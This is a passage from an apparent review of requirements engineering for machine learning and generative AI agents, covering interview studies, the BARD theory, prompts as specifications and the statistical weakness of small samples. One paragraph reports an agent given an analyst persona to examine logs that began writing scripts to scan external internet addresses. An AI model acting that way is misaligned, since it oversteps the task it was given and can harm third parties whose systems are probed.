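Machine learning adds requirements on training data and labels, because a conventional program has no training set. ML teams can borrow least from established practice when writing these requirements.

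It is less clear how much of the remaining difficulty established methods could remove. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of requirements for AI, published up to July 2023. Researchers often used established methods to gather requirements (40 studies) or to model them (26). But of the 77 studies that dealt with writing specifications, only three used an existing method, while 30 proposed a new one. The literature therefore contains little evidence that established methods fail at this step. Borg and colleagues' SMIRK, which has 32 written requirements for the learned component and its data, suggests that ordinary requirements practice can resolve a fair amount of the difficulty.

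### When a prompt sets the behaviour

A generative AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as a database, to carry out a user's task. A team can build one by choosing an existing model and writing a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language. The team doesn't have to collect training images or instruct labellers, so if the difficulties came only from training data, they should largely disappear here.

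In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who had helped define requirements for such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They analysed the interviews in three rounds, looked for new participants who could fill gaps in the emerging theory, and stopped after 11 interviews had added nothing new.

The resulting theory, Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), has four phases. A team works out roughly what the client needs and which parts need an agent, builds the agent, evaluates its behaviour, and discovers requirements that nobody had written down. The team usually then repeats the phases with the new requirements, which increasingly take the form of test criteria.

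In one project, an agent with an analyst persona was supposed to examine logs, but it began writing scripts to scan external internet addresses. The participant proposed completely rewriting its system prompt. Another team reviewed its agent's failures, added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and delayed the release.

Unlike the missing requirement for a pedestrian detector, "do not scan external addresses" is easy to write once someone has thought of it. The team struggles to think of every such prohibition before the agent violates it, and to make sure that the agent complies. Writing a rule into the prompt does not guarantee compliance.

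One participant saw writing the prompt as a decision about requirements, while another saw it as a technical adjustment. Those who later commented on the theory said that the prompt often serves as the main requirements document and replaces a separate specification. The National Academies committee similarly describes training examples as both the material developers build from and the only full statement of what they want.

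In the opinion article *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) object to treating a prompt as a specification. They argue that a prompt usually guides one interaction, while a specification has to remain consistent, verifiable and traceable for as long as the software is in use. A system prompt lasts longer than one interaction, and Cannavale and colleagues advise teams to keep a record of its versions, review it with stakeholders and trace decisions into it. Following this advice would answer part of the objection. The team would still need acceptance criteria outside the prompt, because testers who work only from the prompt have no reason to test for a prohibition it omits.

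In practice, teams judged agents on test sets, edge cases and repeated runs, and the client usually had the final say. One participant described aiming for "a threshold that is acceptable for the client", since there would always be outliers. Such a threshold has the same weakness as an accuracy target if nobody derives it from the harm that a failure could cause. Repeated runs also prove less than they seem to. If an agent handles an edge case correctly in 20 independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as

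1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

at 95% confidence.

Unforeseen edge cases, requirements stated as scores instead of properties, changing requirements and disputes about who decides recur in these projects, but vague labelling instructions do not. Participants did write data requirements, but these concerned the information an agent needs for its work. So at least some of the difficulty remains even when the team does not control a training set. A likely cause is that developers do not program the behaviour step by step and have to test the system to find out what it does.

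The pattern is not universal. One participant on a small, clearly defined project wrote a simple specification at the start, and it needed little change. Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that iteration is also common in ordinary software. They claim that their account of how requirements turn into test criteria during iteration is new.

It is uncertain how far BARD applies to dangerous systems. The 36 participants were 26 developers, five product owners or managers, three architects and two others, with no safety role listed. Cannavale and colleagues expect the theory to fit less well in safety-critical fields, where rules require more to be specified in advance. Six participants gave feedback on the theory and confirmed it, with minor changes to the presentation.

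### Who the researchers interviewed

The table lists the main interview studies of ML projects and, in the last four rows, the studies of conventional software and AI agents. The years show when the interviews took place or, if that is unknown, when the study was published.

| Study | Year | People | Sector and, where known, region | Safety specialists, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelsang and Borg | 2019 | 4 | Research, cars, finance | None |
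| Nahar and colleagues | 2021 | 45 | Many sectors | None listed |
| Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues | 2022 | 13 | Cars; mainly firms in Sweden, China and Japan | – |
| Habibullah and colleagues | 2021–22 | 19 | Cars; Sweden | 1 |
| Heyn, Knauss and colleagues | 2023 | 10 | Cars, telecommunications, cameras, research | 2 |
| Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues | 2024–25 | 19 | Automated driving | – |
| Saeeda and Abraham | 2025 | 16 | Cars; includes Swedish firms | None by job title |
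| Wang and Groth | 2025 | 14 | Mostly finance and audit; EU | – |
| Liebel and colleagues | 2016 | 15 | Cars; Sweden and Austria | None listed |
| Martins and Gorschek | 2020 | 19 | Safety-critical systems | All experienced in the field |
| Brugger and colleagues | 2025 | 30 | Program verification; 19 in Europe, 10 in America, 1 in Asia | None listed |
| Cannavale and colleagues | 2026 | 36 | AI agents; Europe, Canada, United States | None listed |

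The eight ML studies cover 140 people. The number of safety specialists is known for five of the studies, where they make up only three of the 94 participants. Most of what these studies report about safety requirements therefore comes from people who are not responsible for safety analysis. These people can reliably say that they never received a safety requirement, but they may not know whether a safety engineer wrote one that didn't reach them.

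About half of the 140 people took part in the four studies of cars and automated driving, and at least three of those four include Swedish organisations. Companies in one region may share suppliers, consultants and former employees, so their habits may be more alike than those of carmakers elsewhere. Most of the firms are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how often the same company or person appears in several studies.

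The studies also share researchers. Heyn worked on three of the eight ML studies and Saeeda on two others. Knauss worked on the study of training data and runtime monitors, and also on Liebel and colleagues' study of conventional car software. Such experience helps researchers understand practitioners' answers, but they also bring the same questions and expectations from one study to the next.

Counting papers also exaggerates the evidence. The Swedish group interviews, the interviews on training data and, very probably, the labelling interviews and the international survey each appear in two papers. Treating these eight papers as independent studies would count each set of answers twice.

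### From "mentioned" to "common"

Small samples are much better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. If 20% of practitioners had a certain problem and would describe it when interviewed, ten independent interviews would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing it. Estimates from ten interviews are imprecise, however. Six of the ten people interviewed about training data lacked requirements on variety and completeness. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all practitioners would be about 26% to 88%.

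Colleagues in the same company also share projects and managers, so each additional person adds less information. A standard approximation for the number of independent answers is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of people, *m* the number per company and ρ the correlation between colleagues' answers. Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies, or 3.8 per company on average. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, their answers would be worth about eight independent ones. The true number could be lower because most participants spoke in groups and heard each other's answers.

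None of the samples was random, and recruitment through contacts could bias the results either way. People with complaints may be more eager to talk, but a company that works with requirements researchers probably takes requirements more seriously than most. A larger sample would not remove this bias if researchers recruited it in the same way. Brugger and colleagues approached 56 people to recruit 30 participants, and those who declined may have had less interest in verification.

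About two-thirds of the 140 people were probably interviewed before 2023. Their complaint that car standards ignored ML is now partly out of date, because ISO has since published guidance. But people interviewed in 2024 and 2025 still reported vague labelling instructions and outdated requirements.

Many of the researchers took their results back to practitioners, who largely agreed with them. This is useful evidence that the researchers understood what people had told them, but weak evidence that the results apply to other companies. Practitioners who agreed may also have been more likely to reply. Nahar and colleagues heard back from ten of their 45 participants.

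Findings repeated by separate groups are better evidence. Reports of labellers interpreting one specification in different ways appear in both Nahar and colleagues' study of many sectors and the Swedish car interviews. Wang and Groth, working mostly with finance and audit firms, found data teams that did not know what the model needed, and Heyn and colleagues had found the same among engineers. One region's habits or one research group's expectations are unlikely to have produced all of these accounts.

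Respondents to the international survey, like the interviewees, reported that data scientists do much of the requirements work and that customers' goals are often unclear. The survey is the only one of these ML studies large enough to suggest that such problems are common, although its sample was not random either. It did not measure how many safety-critical projects lack a safety requirement, so there is no published percentage.

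Some public documents and datasets show the same faults. The *Mixed Signals* labelling instruction contradicts itself, the original KITTI labels omit hundreds of clear objects, and nobody derived SMIRK's 93% target from a hazard. Neither selective recruitment nor faulty recollection can explain these examples, but they all come from research projects, and companies' own documents may be better or worse.
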